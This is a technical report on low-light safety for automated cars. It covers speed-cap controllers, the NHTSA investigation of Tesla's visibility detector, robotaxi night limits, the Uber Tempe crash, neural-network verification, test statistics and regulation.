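| Fixed envelope | 100% | 94.4% | 50% | 81.5% |
| Adapts to visibility only | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83.3% |
| Adapts to friction only | 100% | 94.4% | 100% | 98.1% |
| VLM-CASE (adapts to both) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fixed envelope failed in ten runs, nine on snow and one in the rain. Adapting to friction alone prevented all nine failures on snow, while adapting to visibility alone prevented only the one in the rain. So the visibility term prevented a failure in one run in 54, and that failure was not a rear-end collision. With the shorter gap, the car had to brake so hard on the wet road that it had too little grip left to steer. A longer gap let it brake gently.

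The visibility term did leave more time to avoid a collision. In the rainy night, the shortest time to collision averaged 4.56 seconds with visibility adaptation alone, 2.93 seconds with friction adaptation alone and 2.71 seconds with the fixed envelope. In a worse emergency, the extra time might prevent a crash.

None of these braking tests took place on a dry road in the dark, where low light would be the only difficulty. The tests with a vehicle at constant speed did isolate visibility, but every controller completed every run, including the one with no envelope. The equations also assume that the gap to the vehicle ahead is known, day or night. The tests therefore don't show whether the longer gap is enough for a car that detects the vehicle ahead late.

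### Nothing ahead, no extra caution

Low-light caution matters most on an empty road, where the hazard has not yet appeared, but the visibility term of VLM-CASE seems to have no effect there. When no vehicle is ahead, the controller fills in a large default gap and a speed difference of zero, which switches car following off. The margin then no longer matters, and the car aims for its normal cruising speed. The friction-based cornering limit still slows the car before curves, because it does not depend on another vehicle.

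In the tests without a vehicle ahead, the researchers varied only the road surface. On snow, the car averaged 44 km/h and completed all 18 runs, while with the fixed envelope it completed six. They ran no such test in the dark, but the formulas imply that a car with a target of 90 km/h would drive at 90 on a dry, straight, unlit road. It would keep a longer gap to any vehicle it met, but would take no precaution against a pedestrian it had not yet detected.

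The 2018 planner contains the remedy. Instead of a large default gap, the code could place an imaginary stationary vehicle at the edge of the view. The braking distance of the vehicle ahead would then be zero, and the formula for the gap would become the stopping rule:

distance covered before braking + own braking distance + margin ≤ seeing distance

This requires a distance in metres, which an index of 0.5 does not provide. Engineers would first have to measure how far away the particular car detects a pedestrian under each combination of labels.

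### Tesla's detector on public roads

The record of Tesla's detector for poor visibility shows what happens when such a detector fails. Tesla's driving system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, relies on cameras alone and requires a person at the wheel who is ready to take over. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it developed a degradation detection system, which checks whether the cameras' view is still clear enough and warns the driver if it isn't. New and existing cars received it as a software update.

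The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating FSD on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. It estimated that 2,410,002 vehicles had the system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the suspected defect as a failure "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility, which would include a failure to slow down.

On 18 March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case from this preliminary phase to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can precede a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, one fatal. According to NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed crashes in similar surroundings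 in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The new phase covers more vehicles, an estimated 3,203,754, but NHTSA now describes the defect more narrowly, as a failure to detect the degraded state and "to warn the driver appropriately". The description no longer covers whether the car should have slowed down by itself.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said publicly that it had eliminated the effect of glare by having the software directly count the light reaching the camera. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed this change or in which cars.

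Nine crashes don't give a crash rate, because nobody has published how far these cars drove in poor visibility without crashing. Tesla also told the regulator that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, so the true number may be higher. The cases do show how the detector failed, and a speed cap that relied on the same detector would have failed with it. If the detector finds no problem until just before the impact, the cap won't lower the speed until then.

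### What the regulator asked in July

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used to train the detector, how often the detector was right and wrong, and where Tesla set the threshold for triggering it. These questions make sense only if the detector is a trained classifier. In that case the written rule still depends on a neural network, but one that is smaller than the driving network, has a simpler task and can be tested separately.

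Raising the detector's warning threshold reduces false alarms but can make it miss more real cases. Suppose the view is seriously degraded in 50 of 10,000 minutes of driving. A sensitive detector catches 90% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. It warns correctly in 45 minutes and needlessly in 199, so about four in five warnings are false. If engineers raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate falls to 0.2%, only about 20 needless warnings remain, but the detector might catch just 30 of the 50 bad minutes. When each warning also slows the car, passengers and following drivers have good reason to prefer the higher threshold. The regulator asks what Tesla changed to reduce needless braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the detector to miss more real cases.

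In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks for the reasons and any tests of the effect on drivers. It also requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and no later step appears to be public. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the case as the engineering analysis opened in March.

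### Darkness is not the suspected defect

The Tesla investigation concerns glare, fog and dust. The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear", and a footnote adds that headlights may clear darkness, as wipers may clear rain. NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke and glare, but does not ask about night.

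The footnote is reasonable for an investigation of blinded cameras, because low sun may make a camera's picture useless, whereas good headlights give it a clear picture of the nearest part of the road. But cameras cannot see as far by headlight as they can in daylight. On the unlit country road, the seeing distance would be 50 m even if every camera worked perfectly. A detector trained to recognise faulty or blinded cameras would correctly report no fault, and a speed cap that depended on it would leave the car at 97 km/h. Low-light caution therefore needs a detector that estimates how far the cameras can see.

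The nine crashes therefore provide evidence about detectors of poor visibility in general, but almost none about how FSD drives on a clear night.

### Robotaxis that stop at 11 pm

A company can also avoid the estimate by not driving in the dark. When Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it took ride requests from 6 am to midnight, according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night*. Tesla later moved the limit to 10 pm, then to 11 pm on 3 October 2026. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the main problem was the risk of running over pets after dark, and that Tesla was "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac".

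A limit on operating hours is the simplest written rule. The booking software needs only a clock to enforce it, and a bad estimate of the seeing distance cannot disable it, but nobody can get a ride after 11 p.m.

The clock is a poor measure of darkness, though. Tangermann (2026) points out in *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night* that the sun was setting in Austin shortly after 7 pm, so it was already dark at 10 and no darker at 11. With the same limit, the cars would drive for over five hours after sunset in early December and for less than two and a half in late June. The rule shortens the time they spend in the dark but doesn't affect how they drive in it.

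Musk's remark may not fully explain the 11 pm limit. OKDiario's *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the limit depended on the work on pets, and that the federal investigation concerns supervised FSD, not the robotaxis. But cameras do have the difficulty he described. According to Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, Tesla's own manuals warn that poorly lit roads can degrade the camera image.

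Waymo's cars, which also carry lidar and radar, operate around the clock. This fits the seeing-distance rule, since a car that can detect obstacles farther away in the dark has less need of a curfew. Extra sensors do not prevent every collision, however, and Tangermann mentions that a Waymo car killed a cat in 2025.

### Written rules in Tempe

Uber had no such curfew in 2018, and its Volvo that killed a pedestrian in Tempe that March was driving at night under written rules. According to the NTSB, the car was doing about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its sensors first detected her, despite the dark, 5.6 seconds before impact. At that speed it was about 110 m away, more than twice the distance the fast automated car would need to stop.

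The car wasted this distance because of the rules applied between detection and braking. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was crossing the road. It detected the danger so late that the built-in one-second delay used up nearly all the remaining time.

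Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic emergency braking, independent of Uber's software, but Uber had designed its system to switch this braking off whenever the computer was driving. A rule outside the main system protects people only if it is active and takes precedence over that system.

A speed cap could have helped, depending on how engineers measured its inputs. The sensors first detected the pedestrian at 110 m, but the software then took 5.4 seconds to begin slowing the car. Engineers who used that distance would also have had to include that delay, which, with braking of 6 m/s², would have given a cap of 59 km/h. If they had counted only the last 24 m, where the software recognised the danger, and allowed for the one-second delay, the cap would have been 43 km/h. Both values are well below the car's actual speed. But if they had combined the 110 m with an assumed reaction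 time of half a second, the cap would have been 120 km/h and would never have slowed the car.

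## What can be verified about a car's behaviour in low light?

Whether a car relies on a speed cap or on learned caution, somebody has to check that it really keeps to a safe speed in the dark. The ideal guarantee would be

for every dark scene x: commanded speed in x ≤ speed allowed by the seeing distance in x

A test drive can show that a car is cautious in the low-light scenes on its route. Showing that it is cautious in every low-light scene, including those nobody has driven through, requires a proof.

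### Passing a range through a network

Formal verification is the attempt to find such a proof. For neural networks, the usual method starts with a range of inputs instead of a single input, passes it through the layers one by one, and calculates a range that the output cannot leave. A network small enough to check by hand might receive only the brightness b, which lies between 0 and 0.2 in the dark:

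h = max(0, 2b + 0.1)

speed = 8 + 10h

Since b lies between 0 and 0.2, the sum 2b + 0.1 lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The sum is never negative, so h has the same range, and the speed lies between 9 and 13 m/s. With a seeing distance of 25 m, the fast automated car may drive at up to 14.6 m/s. The speed therefore stays below the limit at every brightness in the range, including those nobody has tested.

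If the limit were 12 m/s, the proof would fail. A brightness of 0.2 would be a counterexample, because the network drives at 13 m/s at that brightness. A tester who tried only brightnesses of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 would have measured 9, 10, 11 and 12 m/s and found nothing wrong.

In larger networks, the calculated range is often too wide. Suppose that a second unit computes g = max(0, 2b) and that the speed is 8 + 10h − 10g. In the dark, h is always 0.1 more than g, so the speed is 9 m/s. But the simple method treats the ranges of h (0.1 to 0.5) and g (0 to 0.4) separately, so it includes cases where h is high and g is low, and gives a speed between 5 and 13 m/s. Splitting the brightness range in half and calculating each half separately narrows this to between 7 and 11 m/s, and using 16 pieces narrows it to between 8.75 and 9.25 m/s.

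CROWN, a widely used method, instead encloses each unit between two straight-line functions of the input. The 2b in h then cancels the 2b in g, and the answer is exactly 9 m/s. The lines fit less well for units that switch between zero and a positive value within the range, and these errors build up in a deep network. A proof can therefore fail either because the network is unsafe or because the bounds are too loose.

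A proof about one plan can sometimes extend to a whole drive. For instance, the two-weight network that learned from one dark and one daylight example outputs at most 12.0 m/s when the brightness is at most 0.2 and the car is doing at most 15 m/s. The next input speed is then also below 15 m/s, so the same bound applies again, and the car stays at or below 12.0 m/s as long as the brightness stays at or below 0.2. But if the car enters the dark at 25 m/s, the first output can be as high as 19.4 m/s.

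This reasoning works well for networks that receive a few numbers, such as position and speed. With a camera, the next image depends on where the car has gone, and no simple formula gives that image. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to replace the camera with a network that generates images. The proof then applies to the generated images, not to real ones.

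### Darkening one image and describing every night

A darkening filter on a single image is easy to write as a range:

image(s) = day image + s × (darkened image − day image), with s between 0 and 1

The only unknown in the darkening formula is s, the strength of the darkening, so a verifier can check every strength at once. No such formula describes all night scenes, which include lit and unlit roads, wet asphalt, oncoming headlights, and pedestrians in any position and any clothing.

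One could let every pixel vary independently by enough to include a night image, but the range would then also include images with invented lane markings or random speckle. Covering the Wisconsin group's filter would require a range of 40% of the full brightness scale for a middle grey pixel. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a range this large includes images no camera can form, so we learn little about real disturbances from a bound on it.

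Another approach is to learn what realistic images look like. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a generator that builds small grey road images from eight numbers. They connected it to a steering network and verified the combination over ranges of those eight numbers. A typical property was that the car always steers right when the road bends right. They checked five such properties on two steering networks, using images at varying brightness:

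| Brightness, compared with the original | NvidiaNet, properties proved | ResNet18, properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 120% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 60 to 140% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 50 to 150% | not reported | 3 of 5 |

Each successful proof took less than a second, but the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and half brightness is still much lighter than night. Parameshwaran and Wang also built the ranges mainly from samples within two standard deviations of the average, which leaves out unusual scenes, possibly including an unlit road with a pedestrian in black.

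### A proof about steering at night

Ghalan and colleagues came closer to real night driving, though only in the CARLA simulator. They trained small networks to steer along a highway and an urban arterial road. For each road, they trained one network on clear daylight alone and the other on clear daylight, fog, night and low sun. For the proofs, they used the formula above to blend a clear image and a night image taken from the same camera position.

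The researchers first tried to create the fog with a formula. The result looked much like the simulator's fog, but the networks reacted to it far more strongly. Formulas for night had the same problem. In the simulator's night, headlights also brightened about a quarter of the pixels. These findings are a reason to distrust any proof that uses a darkening filter.

To stay in its lane, the car could drift at most 0.67 m to either side. A steady steering error δ moves a car sideways by

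drift = v²T²δ / (2L)

where v is the speed, T is how long the error lasts and L is the distance between the axles. With the study's values, the largest acceptable error is 0.84 degrees. The researchers then calculated how far the night could shift the steering, averaged along the road, at any strength of darkening. They compared the results with three simulated laps in each condition:

| Road | Training | Laps at night | Proof for night |
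|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | clear only | left the lane | failed |
| Highway | four conditions | stayed in the lane | succeeded |
| Arterial | clear only | left the lane | failed |
| Arterial | four conditions | stayed in the lane | failed |

The proof in the last row failed because it allowed the darkness to change from one camera position to the next. The worst combination of darkness levels across the 133 positions shifted the steering by 1.21 times the acceptable error. The simulator makes the whole road equally dark, so no simulated lap could produce this combination. On a real street the light varies from lamp to lamp, though hardly ever in the worst pattern.

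The calculation also found that the steering can shift most at a strength between those of the two original images. For the arterial network trained only on clear images, low sun shifted the steering by 0.37 times the acceptable error at full strength but by 1.87 times at 60% strength, which a check of the full-strength image alone would have missed. This result doesn't explain why the car left its lane in the simulated laps, because those laps used full strength. The researchers have not yet driven at the intermediate strengths.

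Even a successful proof here limits only how far the disturbance shifts the steering from what the same network does in clear conditions, so it doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane. One network received a certificate for low sun although its car used up the entire 0.67 m in the simulated laps. The value of T, 1.85 seconds, also came from fitting the formula to laps on the highway.

A separate controller held the car at 20 mph (32 km/h), so none of this concerns speed. The same method could check a network's planned speed, and it would need no averaging because each image would have its own speed limit. Researchers would first have to measure the seeing distance at each strength of darkening.

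### How large a network can be

The networks that Ghalan and colleagues verified had between 5,152 and 101,888 units. The largest is about the size of Nvidia's early steering network from 2016. The researchers kept their networks small because larger ones take more computation to verify.

An annual competition tests verification software on neural networks. In 2026, these included traffic-sign networks with 0.9 to 1.8 million weights and an image classifier with 138 million, the largest that year (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The maximum was the same in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Driving models built on language models usually have billions of weights.

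These are the sizes of the networks that researchers entered, not necessarily of those the software verified. The questions also covered much less than all night scenes. Some of those for the largest network allowed only one pixel to change. Researchers had shrunk the vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, to at most 76,000 weights. In the transformer problems, each pixel could change by one brightness level out of 255, whereas the Wisconsin filter changes a middle grey by about 100 levels.

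Networks are also hard to verify when the viewpoint changes. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tested the competition's traffic-sign networks with the camera moved by up to 1 m or turned by up to 5 degrees. The software certified none of the cases, but it ran out of time on 178 of them, and the networks may have been safe in some of those.

Verification tools may improve quickly. Two researchers used an AI coding tool to create, in two months, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition. But verifiers can contain errors, and the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer while awarding 10 for a correct one. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a car's computer rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

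### What a cap makes provable

With an outside speed cap, the most important proof is one line long. The commanded speed is the smaller of two numbers, one of which is the cap, so it can never exceed the cap. This holds for a network of any size. It leaves several other statements that engineers have to support in different ways:

| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| The commanded speed never exceeds the cap. | proof |
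| At the capped speed, the car can stop within the reported seeing distance. | proof, for a given reaction time and braking |
| The car reacts and brakes that well on this road. | measurement, and an assumption about the road surface |
| The true seeing distance is at least the reported one. | testing |

The last statement in the table carries most of the risk. If the detector misses 2% of dark scenes, no speed cap applies in those scenes, and the car drives at whatever speed the network proposes. Suppose the network alone would drive too fast in 40% of dark scenes. If the detector's misses are independent of the network's errors, the car drives too fast in 0.8% of dark scenes. If both fail in the same scenes, which is plausible when they use the same cameras, the figure can rise to 2%. It cannot exceed 2%, however badly the network drives, as long as the other statements in the table hold.

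Most of what remains unproved concerns the detector, which engineers can test on images with measured seeing distances, without driving the car through each scene. They also need to know how its misses are spread. A 2% miss rate could mean single missed frames scattered over a drive, which may do little harm, or it could mean that the detector fails on one entire road in 50.

### What a clean test run shows

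Testing can put an upper bound on a failure rate but cannot show that it is zero. If a system fails in a share p of all cases, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this probability is about 5% when p is 1%, and lower when p is higher, so 300 trials without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the failure rate.

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
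|---|---|
| 149 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The bound on the failure rate holds only if the trials are independent. If testers record ten scenes on each of 30 streets, and the system tends to succeed or fail on a whole street, they have closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and the bound rises to about 10%. The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions they sampled. Runs without failures under street lamps do not establish a bound for unlit roads, and a software update may make the old trials irrelevant.

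Serious crashes are so rare that cars must drive enormous distances before their crash rates can be compared. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km. Automated cars would have to drive about 6.62 billion test kilometres to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that they do better. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles (about 320 million km) are about a twentieth of that, and they include daytime driving.

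Utesch and colleagues suggest making tests more informative by using what is known about a system to provoke errors with little effort. For low light, testers might place a dummy in black clothing at the darkest bend on a route. This finds faults faster than random sampling, but the results don't give a failure rate for ordinary roads.

Another proposed test is "shadowing", in which the system runs in a car without controlling it, and researchers compare its decisions with the human driver's. This is safe and produces a lot of data. But it is a flawed test of low-light caution, because the drivers in the Swedish traffic counts did not slow down for darkness either.

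### Confidence measured against stopping distance

A better test checks whether the system detects an object while the car still has room to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran such a test in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (February 2026). They simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). Five object detectors processed the camera images, and each gave a confidence between 0 and 1 that the sign was there. To pass, their average confidence had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of 25.55 m, and remain at or above 0.75 after that.

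The researchers ran 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and obstructions, then 1,056 more with harsher settings. In clear daylight with nothing in the way, the detectors passed easily. Of the weather and lighting settings, dense fog and a low or absent sun did the most damage. Some of the failures they describe in detail can be compared:

| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Where confidence reached 0.75 |
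|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | about 0 | below 13.55 m |
| Night with heavy rain, ambulance partly hiding the sign | about 0 | about 12.55 m |
| Clear day, sign with altered colours and texture | 0.40 | lastingly from about 8 m |
| Fog and low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

In the first two rows, the ambulance accounts for nearly all of the delay, and night and rain together add only about another metre. None of the detailed examples shows darkness alone, so they provide little evidence of how much it shortens the seeing distance. Researchers could use the method to measure this by changing only the light.

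Such a measurement could be converted directly into a maximum speed. If the confidence becomes high enough only at 12.55 m, the study's stopping formula gives a maximum of 29 km/h on dry asphalt, not 48, and about 21 km/h on wet asphalt. The study used the dry stopping distance even in heavy rain, so its test was too lenient in those conditions.

The study also shows why a detector of poor visibility should not rely on disagreement between networks. In one of two runs with a real car, at 25 mph (40 km/h), a person partly hid the sign. At the stopping distance of 19 m, all five networks failed to detect the sign, so a monitor based on disagreement would not have flagged the error.

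An average confidence of 0.75 doesn't mean that the networks find the sign three times in four, and the researchers chose this threshold for their particular test. To turn it into a seeing distance, somebody would have to repeat the approach to the sign many times and count the detections. The simulator also simplifies the weather and leaves out motion blur, so there is reason to repeat the test on a real road at night.

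### What rules and standards ask for

Ghalan and colleagues name several standards that apply to automated cars. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned. In low light, for example, a working camera may still detect a pedestrian too late. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components, and UL 4600 covers the autonomous product as a whole. According to Ghalan and colleagues, all of these standards depend on someone being able to list the ways a system may fail, which is hardest for end-to-end networks.

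Companies respond by assembling a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The evidence may concern the car's behaviour, the network's internals or the development process. For low light, a safety case might combine a proof that the code enforces the cap, measurements of the brakes, and test results for the detector.

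In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They are a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation under which authorities approve vehicles. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the contracting countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

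According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, write a safety case, monitor their vehicles after launch, and test them in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. These requirements mainly concern behaviour and company procedures. A manufacturer can include evidence about a network's internals in the safety case, but the summary does not list it as compulsory. Sidley notes that the regulation sets no single performance threshold, so each manufacturer probably has to justify its own choice of speed in the dark.

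A lot will depend on how strictly authorities examine those arguments. A draft guidance document includes advice on how to establish that a simulation is credible, but delegates were still discussing revisions in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Credibility matters especially for darkness, since the networks in Ghalan and colleagues' study reacted so differently to two versions of the same fog. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

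### Do regulators need to look inside the network?

Utesch and colleagues argue that regulators can approve a car based on its behaviour, as they already do with human drivers. An examiner issues a licence after a theory test and a drive, without knowing how the learner's brain makes decisions. The researchers would adapt this to automated cars, with shadowing as the theory test and supervised driving on public roads as the practical test.

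Utesch and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with a learner driver. A learner has 16 to 21 years of experience of the world and can apply a rule learned in a few situations to many others. An examiner who sees a learner slow down on one dark road can reasonably expect the learner to slow down on the next. A network may treat the two roads differently, and Utesch and colleagues accept that testers cannot rule out its errors as they can in ordinary software.

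Correct behaviour can also have the wrong cause, as when a backup system stopped the Motional car for a cyclist on the test track.

The case against requiring internal evidence is that it is still unreliable. In the planner that Gagvani and colleagues studied, a feature's response to an image poorly predicted its effect on braking, so a company could present a feature that convincingly detects darkness in a car that doesn't slow down in the dark. Proving properties of the network requires access to its weights, which companies may not want to share, although Ghalan and colleagues note that the developer or an outside assessor can carry out the proofs.

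The disagreement comes down to how well the tests represent the roads where the car will drive. If testers could sample those roads fairly and in large enough numbers, the reasons for the car's behaviour would matter little. They can't do this for rare dark scenes, where knowing the reasons helps them predict when the car will fail. For now, it seems best to pass or fail a car on its behaviour and to use the network's internals to choose what to test.

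Suppose a car completes 300 night trials without a failure, and feature editing then shows that it slows mainly in response to tail lights. If 290 of the trials had a vehicle ahead, only ten tested the car on an empty road. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1% when all 300 trials are pooled, but 26% for empty roads alone. The safety case therefore needs several hundred more trials on empty roads, and nobody would have known this from the car's behaviour in traffic.

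Engineers could get an early warning after a software update by repeating the edits on matched day and night images and checking whether the feature that used to slow the car still does. If it doesn't, the old night trials no longer support the safety case.

A linear probe for a short view could also run in the car as a second detector for the speed cap. The probe uses activations that come from the same camera images, so the two detectors may well miss the same scenes. If each missed 2% of dark scenes independently, both would miss only 0.04%. Engineers would need about 7,500 independent dark trials without a joint miss to show that the rate is that low.
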